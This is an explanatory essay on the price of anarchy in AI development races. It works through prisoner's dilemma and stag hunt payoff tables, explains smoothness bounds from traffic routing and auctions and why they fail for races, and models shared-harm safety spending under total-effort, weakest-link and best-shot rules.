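# How inefficient can AI development races be, and what limits the loss?

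## What is the price of anarchy, and what game are AI developers playing?

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when each member pursues its own interest instead of following the plan that is best for the group. It is the cost that results from self-interested choices divided by the lowest cost the group could have achieved together. A value of 1 means no loss, and a value of 2 means the group bears twice the cost it needed to. Computer scientists introduced it in 1999 to study internet traffic, and economists and operations researchers have since adopted it.

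Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, may face a loss of this kind. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, the best-known case in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

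### Two developers, four outcomes

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and the cost or payoff each receives for every combination of choices. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to work carefully or fast. Working fast means cutting safety spending, which is the resources a developer uses, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of a catastrophe.

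The developer that finishes first wins a prize worth 8, and missing it counts as a cost of 8. A fast developer always beats a careful one. Two developers moving at the same pace have even chances, so each has an expected cost of 4. Each developer that works fast also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both, which adds 3 to A's expected cost and 3 to B's. The numbers are illustrative. In the table, A's cost comes first and B's second.

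| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 11, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 11 | 10, 10 |

If B is careful, A loses 4 by being careful and 3 by working fast. If B works fast, A loses 11 by being careful and 10 by working fast. A does better by working fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both work fast and each loses 10, although each would lose only 4 if both were careful.

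When both developers work fast, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices with the lowest total cost to everyone counted. If we count only the two developers, the optimum is for both to be careful, with a total cost of 8.

The two differ because of an externality, an effect of one player's choice that falls on somebody else and that the player therefore has no reason to weigh. When A switches to speed against a careful B, A gains 4 in prize chances and takes on 3 of expected harm, so it comes out ahead by 1. B loses 4 in prize chances and also takes on 3 of harm. The prize chances only move from B to A, so the combined loss is the 6 units of harm. A's internalised share, the fraction of the harm from its own choice that a developer bears itself, is one half.

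Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set up much the same game for two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Each country picks a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk, and the first to reach AGI gets a first-mover payoff. Two countries such as the United States and China can then end up in a situation where either would be worse off switching strategies alone, though both would gain by switching together. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between these two countries, but the bad equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

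### The worst equilibrium and the best one

In *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed dividing the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest achievable social cost. They called the result the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou renamed it the price of anarchy in 2001, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017).

Their simplest example has two users, each sending one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. Social cost is the load on the busier link. If both users choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing its own odds. They pick the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5. It would be 1 if they used separate links, so the ratio is 3/2.

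Using separate links is also an equilibrium in this example, since neither user would want to move. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure how much is lost without coordination. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which in their view assumes some coordination. The ratio for the best equilibrium is called the price of stability, and it equals 1 in this example. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, uses it to study networks that self-interested users build together. It suits situations where somebody can propose a solution to the players but cannot force them to stick to it.

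In the developers' table, the only equilibrium costs 20 in total and the optimum costs 8, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 20/8 = 2.5. A proposal that both be careful would fail here because each developer would gain by breaking it.

A modest change in the assumptions makes the two ratios differ. Suppose each developer's expected loss from the catastrophe is 5 as soon as either one cuts safety, and a second cut doesn't increase that loss.

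| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 13, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, 13 | 9, 9 |

Each developer now does better to take care if the other does (a cost of 4 rather than 5), but still does better to speed if the other speeds (9 rather than 13). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In the worst equilibrium, both speed and the total cost is 18, compared with 8 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 2.25. The best equilibrium is the optimum, so the price of stability is 1. Here the developers mainly need assurance that the other will take care, whereas in the first table they would need different incentives.

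Researchers disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the answer depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its system. If q is that probability, W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster, then building while the rival pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. If both sides pause, the payoff is zero, so building alone is better than pausing too only when q is below W/(W + D). For example, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once q passes 10 percent. This simple model assumes that a pause by both sides removes the danger entirely.

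*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much gloomier result by starting from a race already under way, in which each player takes the rival's acceleration as given. A player then bears the cost of catastrophe whether it races or waits, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in the right-hand column of the second table, where A bears the harm of 5 either way and only the prize accounts for the difference between 9 and 13. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a developer expects its rival to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that either view can hold, using a model of two firms that adjust their speed continuously. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint by two level firms is not. When the risk is high, only restraint is an equilibrium. At intermediate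 levels of risk, both are.

### Costs, welfare and the sign problem

When a game has payoffs to maximise instead of costs to minimise, the ratio is inverted. The price of anarchy is then the welfare of the optimum divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium (or of the best one, for the price of stability), so 1 still means no loss. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* specifies that welfare must always be positive.

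That condition can easily fail in a race. If the first table counted the prize as a gain of 8 for the winner, instead of counting a missed prize as a cost, two careful developers would expect 4 each and two fast ones would expect 4 minus 6, or −2 each. Dividing the totals, 8 by −4, gives no useful ratio. If each developer already owned a business worth 10, the totals would be 28 and 16 and the ratio would be 1.75. The ratio depends on the starting point for counting payoffs, even though the game, the choices in it and the gap of 12 between optimum and equilibrium stay the same.

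Total welfare in an AI race could realistically be negative. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A price of anarchy defined as a ratio of welfare levels is not meaningful in that case, so one has to use costs or the difference between optimal and equilibrium welfare instead.

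### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example of the price of anarchy in 1920, before the term existed. In the usual modern version, many drivers travel from a suburb to a train station by one of two roads. The long, wide road always takes one hour. The short, narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so no driver has a reason to avoid it. In equilibrium everybody uses it and everybody needs an hour. A planner would instead choose x to minimise the average travel time:

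(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still take an hour, and the other half take thirty minutes. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Because the game has only one equilibrium, the price of stability is also 4/3. The externality is the delay that each driver on the narrow road causes the others.

One third is also the most that selfish routing can add to total travel time on any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic. Real networks may do better. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate for Singapore that puts an upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the ratio of selfish to optimal travel time.

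### What a race has that traffic lacks

Models of AI races generally combine a prize for arriving first, a trade-off between speed and safety, and a catastrophe that can hit everyone.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. The decisiveness of the race is how strongly a small lead raises those odds. In the developers' table, decisiveness is at its maximum because a fast developer always beats a careful one. Tan likewise assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing.

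The trade-off between speed and safety arises because both draw on the same resources. In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. A lab at full speed puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that developers who do not bear the full risk may cut safety to improve their chance of being first, but that those who face little or no trade-off keep safety high even when they are close rivals.

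Fudenberg and Koh model the catastrophe as an event that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, so the lagging firm is no safer than the leader.

Traffic has rough counterparts to two of these ingredients, but not to the prize. Choosing the narrow road resembles choosing speed. Congestion is a harm that road users impose on one another, though a driver can escape it by taking the other road, whereas a careful developer cannot escape a catastrophe that its rival causes. Pigou's drivers want to reach the station soon and don't care whether they arrive before anyone else. A developer gains simply from being ahead of its rivals, and since only one of them can win, any increase in its chance of winning reduces the others' chances. Developers therefore have a motive to speed up that adds nothing to their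 combined payoff, as well as the ordinary motive to ignore harm that falls on others.

### Whose costs count as social

"Social" cost can mean the cost to the developers alone or to the developers and the public together, and the choice can change the price of anarchy by a large factor. Suppose each fast developer in the first table also imposes an expected harm of 24 on people outside both companies. The developers' own costs don't change, so they both still work fast. The total cost at the equilibrium rises from 20 to 68, the optimum remains 8, and the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to 8.5.

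Counting the public can also favor working fast, because people outside the companies benefit from getting better AI sooner. If each fast developer brought the public benefits worth more than 30, those benefits would outweigh the 24 of harm to the public and the 6 of harm to the developers, and the social optimum would be for both to work fast.

Published models differ in whose gains and losses they count. Gan's benchmark is a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, which the paper distinguishes from a social optimum because it leaves out benefits to consumers and losses beyond the labs' own stakes. In Tan's two-player game, each player counts its own loss from ruin, D, and the planner counts 2D, which still excludes losses to anyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only effect of disaster is to end the firms' profits, and they remark that firms would find restraint easier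 to sustain if they took wider social losses into account. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, distinguish between what competing firms do, what would maximise their joint profit, and what would be best for society. They show that competition can lead to deployment that is too early for society even where the firms' joint interest coincides with society's. They also describe cases where deployment comes too late because firms hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

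Most of this literature compares an equilibrium with some optimum but doesn't call the result a price of anarchy, so its findings need some translation. Gan, for instance, reports that three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. That is a ratio of nearly 4, but it only compares durations. A slower passage lowers the risk and also postpones the profits, and a price of anarchy would have to measure both in the same unit. Fudenberg and Koh sort their results by which equilibria exist. Where racing and restraint are both equilibria, the loss from racing gives a lower limit for the price of anarchy, since their game may have other equilibria that are worse than racing. The loss from restraint gives an upper limit for the price of stability, since there may also be equilibria that are better than restraint.

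## Why do traffic and auction games have a ceiling on the loss, and do races share it?

Some games have a ceiling on the loss from selfish behavior that holds whatever the details of the case. For example, the limit of 4/3 for road networks with linear delays applies to any number of roads in any layout. Such a ceiling would be valuable for AI races, because nobody knows exactly what costs and payoffs developers face. The ceilings for traffic and auctions come from much the same short proof, so we can check which of its assumptions hold in a race.

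### The main bounds

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved the limit of 4/3 for linear delays, assuming that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and that all of it has to travel. Pigou's two roads show that the limit can't be lower under these assumptions.

The limit rises to 5/2 when individual players are large enough to affect the delays. This limit applies to congestion games, where each player chooses a set of resources, such as the links of a route, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. The costs must again be linear, meaning a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of users.

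A game with three players and six resources reaches this limit. Each player has one resource of type a and one of type b, and the cost of using a resource equals its number of users. The players are arranged in a circle, and each can use either its own two resources or the other two players' a's and the next player's b. If all three use their own, each has a cost of 2. If all three use the others' resources, each a has two users and each b has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who then switched to its own resources would share the a with two others and the b with one, so its cost would still be 3 + 2 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 15 instead of 6.

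In auctions, the loss arises when the item goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most. Payments don't count as a loss because the auctioneer receives them. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount of the bid. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) shows that every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 1.58. If the bidders' values are independent, the guaranteed share is 1 − 1/e², or about 86 percent. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proves that no higher share can be guaranteed.

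The all-pay auction is closer to a race because even the losing bidders pay. Its equilibria achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis found that the limit is 3 when bidders have budgets and welfare counts each bidder's value only up to that budget (*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, 2026).

Some auctions have no ceiling on the loss. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 0.01 and bids 1, while another values it at 1 and bids 0. The second bidder would have to pay 1 to win, so neither gains by changing their bid, and the price of anarchy is 100. It grows without limit as the first bidder's value approaches zero. Researchers exclude such cases by assuming that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them.

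### The smoothness argument

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many of these bounds follow from one short proof, the smoothness argument. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the social optimum. Cᵢ(s) is the cost to player i in outcome s, and C(s) is the total cost:

C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s)

Now imagine that player i alone switches to the choice it would make in the optimum, while everyone else stays put. Its cost becomes Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ), where s₋ᵢ stands for the others' choices. Because s is an equilibrium, the switch cannot lower that player's cost. The same is true for every other player who switches alone, so adding up these separate switches gives

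C(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)

The last step needs a property of the game. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

Together, the two inequalities give C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s). If μ is below 1, one can subtract μ·C(s) from both sides and divide, which gives

C(s) / C(s*) ≤ λ / (1 − μ)

Roughly, μ is the fraction of the current cost that players still bear after each switches alone. The bound gets weaker as μ approaches 1.

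In congestion games with linear costs, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. These values come from an inequality that is true for all whole numbers y and z from zero upwards:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

On a resource where each user's cost equals the number of users, the total cost is y² with y users in the optimum and z² with z users in the equilibrium. If one of the y players switches to it from the equilibrium, it has at most z + 1 users, so the y separate switches cost at most y(z + 1) on this resource. For whole numbers, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². Adding this up over all resources gives the smoothness condition, so the limit is (5/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 5/2. The two sides of the inequality are equal when y is 1 and z is 1 or 2, which are the loads in the three-player example.

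The players in that example are indifferent between staying and switching. If players would clearly lose by switching, the limit is lower. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) gives the lower limit as λ/(1 − μ + S), where S is the stability margin of the equilibrium.

The proof for first-price auctions also relies on a switch that a player can make alone. A bidder who values the item at v can bid v/2. If this bid wins, the bidder gains v/2. If it loses, the bidder gains nothing, but the current price p must be at least v/2. Either way, the gain is at least v/2 − p. In equilibrium, the bidders' combined gains are therefore at least v/2 − p, where v is the highest bidder's value for the item. The auctioneer receives p, so total welfare is at least v/2, half of the optimum. A suitably randomized bid raises this guarantee from half to 1 − 1/e of the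 optimum. For all-pay auctions, the proof has the highest-value bidder switch to a random bid between 0 and v. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) introduced this version for auctions.

### Players who learn, and players with private information

The smoothness condition covers every outcome s, including those that are not equilibria, so the bound can hold even when players never reach an equilibrium. Suppose that players repeat a game many times, and that each does at least as well on average as it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. Game theorists call this no-regret learning, and several simple algorithms achieve it. The proof requires only that each player do no worse on average than if it had always made its optimal choice sᵢ*, and no-regret players meet that requirement. Over many rounds, their average cost therefore stays within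 the same limit of λ/(1 − μ).

The bound also weakens only gradually when players make small mistakes. If each player's cost is within 10 percent of the lowest it could get by switching, the limit rises from 2.5 to 2.89. But the guarantee doesn't cover every way players might adjust. Roughgarden cites smooth games with k players in which players who take turns making their best reply can get stuck among outcomes with only 1/k of the best possible welfare.

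The Bayesian price of anarchy is the same ratio for games in which players have private information, computed from expected costs or welfare. In these games, a player's optimal choice may depend on information that only the others have. In the proof, the player therefore draws a random guess about that information from the known distribution and makes the choice that would be optimal if the guess were right. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, proved that smoothness bounds then carry over unchanged, provided that the players' private information is independent.

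No general theorem of this kind exists for correlated information. A player's own information then reveals something about how its rivals will act, and the random guesses no longer match their behavior. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) calculates the difference for valid utility games, which include competition over where to build facilities. With independent information, equilibria achieve at least half of the best welfare. With correlated information and n players, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The first-price auction for a single item is an exception because a bidder can bid half its own value without knowing anything about the others.

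### Steep delays remove the ceiling

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that the ceiling on the loss is no higher for complicated road networks than for a few parallel roads. The ceiling depends on how steeply delays can rise with traffic. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's example takes x^d hours instead of x. In equilibrium, everybody still uses it and needs an hour. A planner would send only a fraction (d + 1)^(−1/d) of the drivers there, which lowers the average time to 1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d) hours.

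| d | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Average time at the optimum (hours) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.615 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.528 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

With d = 100, the planner keeps fewer than 5 percent of drivers off the narrow road, and the rest arrive in 36 seconds. Without the planner, every driver needs an hour. The ratio grows without limit as d increases, roughly in proportion to d/ln d. In congestion games with large players, the worst ratio grows exponentially with d but doesn't depend on the number of players.

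Queue delays show the same pattern, since they become extremely long as traffic approaches capacity. The formula in Roughgarden's 2002 paper gives a limit of 2.1 if traffic can reach 90 percent of the smallest link's capacity, and 5.5 if it can reach 99 percent. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, however steeply delays rise, the total delay of selfish traffic never exceeds that of the best routing of twice as much traffic.

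### Do the assumptions hold in a race?

The proof starts by treating the social cost as the sum of the players' own costs. That works for a race if only the developers count. If the public also suffers, the social cost exceeds the developers' combined costs, and this first step fails. In the earlier example where each fast developer does 24 units of harm to outsiders, the developers bear 20 of the total cost of 68, and a limit on their share would not limit the 48 that outsiders bear.

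Adding up costs also assumes that a unit of loss means the same for every player. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that standard utility theory doesn't justify this assumption. Rescaling one player's utility can change both the price of anarchy and the smoothness condition. They propose multiplying utilities instead of adding them, which avoids the problem. Adding is easier to defend for companies that count in dollars than for rival governments.

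The assumption that fails most clearly is that a player can escape most of a bad outcome by switching alone. In the stag hunt from the previous section, each developer loses D if either one cuts safety. The total cost is 8 when both developers are careful and 8 + 2D when both are fast. A developer that switches to careful work while its rival stays fast loses the prize and still bears the full harm, so its cost is 8 + D. The costs of the two separate switches add up to 16 + 2D, which equals C(s*) + C(s), so λ = 1 and μ = 1, and the bound λ/(1 − μ) is infinite.

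The loss itself has no ceiling either. Both developers working fast is an equilibrium for any D, and the price of anarchy is 1 + D/4, which is 2.25 for D = 5, as before, and 26 for D = 100. By contrast, if the narrow road in Pigou's original example takes 10x hours instead of x, most drivers avoid it, and the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1.03. A developer has no similar way to avoid a catastrophe that its rival may cause.

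Most races probably lie between these two cases. Suppose that when both developers are fast, each expects a harm of D, and that a switch to careful work by one of them removes a fraction r of that harm for both. If both are careful, the harm is zero. The two switches then cost 16 + 2(1 − r)D, which one can rewrite as

(1 + r)·8 + (1 − r)·(8 + 2D)

So λ = 1 + r and μ = 1 − r, and the ceiling is (1 + r)/r, or 1 + 1/r. This is a calculation for the two-developer example, not a published theorem. For r up to one half, the smoothness inequality holds in all four outcomes when s* is the optimum, so the ceiling also applies to developers that use no-regret learning. In the original prisoner's dilemma, one developer's switch removes 3 of the 6 units of harm that each faces, so r = 1/2 and the ceiling is 3. The actual price of anarchy is 2.5. If a switch removes only a tenth of the harm, the ceiling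 is 11.

These figures depend on counting a missed prize as a cost, which gives the optimum a cost of 8. If only the harm counted, the optimum would have a cost of zero, so no finite ratio would exist.

The fraction r depends on how the probability of a catastrophe rises with the number of fast developers. Suppose there are two, and each independently causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 percent. If one switches to safe development, the risk falls from 1.99 to 1 percent, or by almost half, and the ceiling is about 3. If each instead causes a catastrophe with a probability of 90 percent, the switch only reduces the risk from 99 to 90 percent, and the ceiling is 12. When the technology is more dangerous, one developer's restraint can therefore remove a smaller share of the risk.

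Steepness also affects the loss differently in races than in traffic. The worst case is a risk that rises steeply with the first unsafe developer and then levels off, because no single developer can bring it down again. A risk that rises steeply only when the last developer becomes unsafe is less of a problem for a small group, since any one developer can remove most of it. In a very large group, each developer has so little influence that it would ignore even a steep rise, as Pigou's drivers do.

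The auction bounds fail for related reasons. A bidder can stay out of an auction and lose nothing, whatever the others do, while a developer that leaves the race is still exposed to the catastrophe. The all-pay guarantee also depends on counting every bid as income for the auctioneer, but much of what developers spend on speed may benefit nobody. The guarantee of one half for valid utility games requires each player to receive at least as much as it adds to total welfare. A developer that works carefully receives only part of the resulting benefit, because its rivals also become safer.

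The loss can be unlimited when a group funds a public good. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a group whose members bid towards a shared project, such as a bridge, which goes ahead only if the bids cover its cost. Suppose the project costs 10 and two people value it at 8 each. Bidding nothing is an equilibrium, because neither person gains by offering the full 10 alone. Welfare is then 0 instead of 6, so the ratio of the best possible welfare to the equilibrium welfare is infinite. Safety has the same structure if it works only when every developer pays for it.

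The extensions to learning and private information are also doubtful in a race. No-regret learning is about averages over many rounds, but developers cannot learn from a long series of catastrophes. Developers' private information about risk is likely to be correlated, because their tests and experiments are evidence about the same kind of hazard. So even a race that met the smoothness condition might lack a good Bayesian bound.

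The smoothness method is still useful for new problems. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) applies it to a game about the choice of ranking algorithms and finds λ = μ = 1. This guarantees half of the best welfare, because the guaranteed share in games about payoffs is λ/(1 + μ). An analysis of races can still compare each developer's current cost with its cost if it alone switched to its optimal choice. But it cannot reuse 4/3, 5/2 or the auction guarantees, which all depend on features that races lack, so λ and μ have to be derived from the race itself.

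A race that fails the smoothness condition may still have a limited loss. In some games where players build a network together, everyone's cost is infinite if the network splits in two. One player's change of strategy could split it, so these games are not smooth for any finite λ and μ. Researchers have still proved useful limits for them by looking at how the other players behave in equilibrium.

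## How large is the loss when developers share a harm but no prize is at stake?

Developers have a reason to spend too little on safety even when nobody is racing. Much of the harm from an AI system falls on others, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A game without a prize shows how much of the loss comes from shared harm alone. The size of that loss depends mainly on how the developers' efforts combine into overall safety.

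### The baseline model

Suppose N identical developers each decide how much to spend on safety. Developer i spends sᵢ, and S is the total. The probability of a catastrophe is exp(−S), so each further unit of spending removes 63 percent of the remaining risk, whoever pays for it. A catastrophe costs every developer L. Harm to the public is left out for now. Each developer wants to minimise

sᵢ + L·exp(−S)

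A unit of safety costs 1, so L = 100 means that a developer would lose as much from a catastrophe as it would spend on 100 units of safety. With no spending on safety, a catastrophe is certain. If the risk with no spending were 20 percent instead, the only change would be to replace L with 0.2L.

A little more spending reduces a developer's own expected harm at a rate of L·exp(−S). The developer gains by spending more as long as this rate is above 1. For L above 1, total spending in equilibrium is therefore ln L, and the risk of a catastrophe is 1/L. The same spending reduces the harm to the whole group at N times that rate, so the social optimum is ln(NL), with a risk of 1/(NL). Adding up harm and spending gives a total cost of N + ln L in equilibrium and 1 + ln(NL) at the optimum. The price of anarchy is

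(N + ln L) / (1 + ln(NL))

This formula, like the others for the baseline model, is a calculation worked here and not a published theorem. For L = 100, it gives these values:

| Developers | Safety spending, equilibrium | Safety spending, optimum | Risk, equilibrium | Risk, optimum | Total cost, equilibrium | Total cost, optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 5.30 | 1% | 0.5% | 6.61 | 6.30 | 1.05 |
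| 3 | 4.61 | 5.70 | 1% | 0.33% | 7.61 | 6.70 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 1% | 0.1% | 14.61 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 1% | 0.01% | 104.61 | 10.21 | 10.2 |

Two or three developers lose very little. Ten developers run ten times the optimal risk, but their total cost is less than twice the optimum, because the first units of safety are so valuable that self-interested developers still buy two thirds of the optimal amount. Spending another 2.3 units would reduce the group's expected harm by 9 units, so the net loss is 6.7 units.

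This net loss is N − 1 − ln N, which doesn't depend on L. A worse catastrophe makes selfish developers more careful too, and the price of anarchy falls because the same loss is divided by a larger total. With ten developers, the price of anarchy is 3.03 at L = 1, 1.85 at L = 100 and 1.39 at L = 1,000,000. It is highest when the harm is just too small for any single developer to act on. Less effective safety measures have the same effect as a smaller L. If a unit of spending achieved only a hundredth as much, the price of anarchy at L = 100 would rise from 1.85 to 3.03.

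In equilibrium, the developers spend ln L units in total. Any division of that total among them is an equilibrium, because each developer only fills the gap that the others leave. If one developer commits to an extra unit, the others together cut their spending by one unit, provided they were spending at least that much. All these equilibria have the same total cost, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy.

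How the expense is divided matters a great deal to the developers themselves. If one of two developers pays for everything at L = 100, its cost is 5.61 and the other's is 1. Moving to the social optimum would raise the payer's cost to 5.80 and lower the other's to 0.50, so the payer would refuse unless the other shared the expense.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, analyze the same kind of game for computer users whose safety costs differ. The risk can be any function of total spending that falls at a diminishing rate. Both in equilibrium and at the optimum, only the user with the lowest cost per unit invests, but that user invests more at the optimum. Naghizadeh and Liu also design a system of payments that would bring about the optimum.

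### A ceiling that depends on the internalised share

The baseline model has a ceiling on the loss, and the proof doesn't need the smoothness condition. Let H be the total harm to the developers and K their total spending on safety, so that the social cost is H + K. Suppose an equilibrium s minimises H/ρ + K for some number ρ of at least 1. Comparing it with the social optimum s* gives

H(s) + K(s) ≤ ρ·[H(s)/ρ + K(s)] ≤ ρ·[H(s*)/ρ + K(s*)] ≤ ρ·[H(s*) + K(s*)]

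The middle step holds because s minimises the expression in brackets, and the other two hold because ρ is at least 1. The price of anarchy is therefore at most ρ, provided every equilibrium minimises this expression.

In the baseline model, ρ = N. Total harm H is N·L·exp(−S), so H/N + K is L·exp(−S) + S. When one developer changes its spending, this expression changes by exactly as much as that developer's own cost does, which makes it a potential function. Roughgarden, in *Potential functions and the inefficiency of equilibria*, uses them to bound the loss in routing, resource allocation and network design games.

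With ten developers, the baseline model's ratio is 1.85, far below the ceiling of 10, but other kinds of risk can come close to that ceiling. Suppose a safety measure costs 1.01 and would save each of ten developers a harm of 1. Any developer could buy it for the whole group, but none does, because the buyer would spend 1.01 to avoid a harm of 1. Together they lose 10 instead of 1.01, a ratio of 9.9. The ratio is much lower in the baseline model because developers can buy safety in small amounts, and the first of these are worth buying even alone.

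Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand (2011), in *How Bad Are Selfish Investments in Network Security?*, proved similar limits for two models of computer users. In their effective-investment model, a user's risk depends on a weighted sum of everyone's spending, with a weight of 1 on the user's own. The price of anarchy is at most 1 plus the largest total weight that any one user's spending has for the others. With ten users and all weights equal to 1, the limit is 10, as in the baseline model. If each user's spending helps each of the other nine a tenth as much as it helps the spender, the limit is 1.9.

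In the bad-traffic model, harm comes from the traffic between pairs of users and depends on what both of them spend. The price of anarchy is at most 1 plus the largest ratio between the harm to one member of a pair and the harm to the other. If the two members of each pair are always harmed equally, the price of anarchy is at most 2, however many users there are.

When all players are in the same position, these limits equal 1 divided by the internalised share. The limit is 10 if each developer bears one tenth of the harm its spending could prevent, and 2 if each user bears half of it. A worldwide catastrophe resembles the baseline model more than the traffic model, since one developer's precautions would protect all the others.

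### When the most or least careful developer decides

The baseline model assumes that safety depends on total effort, the sum of what all developers do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes this from the weakest-link rule, under which reliability depends on the lowest effort, and the best-shot rule, under which it depends on the highest. In AI development, total effort would suit safety research that all developers can use. The weakest-link rule would suit a danger that any single lab could release, and the best-shot rule would suit a problem that one lab could solve for everybody.

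To apply the weakest-link rule to the baseline model, let S be the lowest amount that any developer spends. A developer then gains nothing by spending more than the others. Spending less saves it money but raises the risk for everyone, including itself. If the others all spend the same amount, a developer does best to match them as long as that amount is no more than ln L. Every common level from 0 to ln L is therefore an equilibrium.

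The social optimum is the highest of these levels, ln L, because raising the common level costs each developer exactly what it costs the group per member. The price of stability is 1. In the worst equilibrium, nobody spends anything and each developer loses L, compared with 1 + ln L at the optimum. The price of anarchy is

L / (1 + ln L)

This is 17.8 at L = 100 and about 67,500 at L = 1,000,000, whatever the number of developers. A worse catastrophe lowers the ratio under total effort but raises it under the weakest-link rule, as in the stag hunt.

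The good equilibrium may also be fragile. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models computer users who can either protect a shared network or insure themselves, for example by keeping backups. In a large group, even a tiny chance that any given user fails to protect the network makes users give up on protection and rely on insurance instead. Developers have no backup for a catastrophe. If each of ten developers independently has a 5 percent chance of neglecting safety entirely, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. In the baseline model with the weakest-link rule, one such developer makes a catastrophe certain, however much the others spend.

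Under the best-shot rule, only the largest amount spent by any one developer counts. In equilibrium, one developer spends ln L and the others spend nothing. At the optimum, one developer spends ln(NL). The total costs are the same as under the total-effort rule, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is again (N + ln L)/(1 + ln(NL)).

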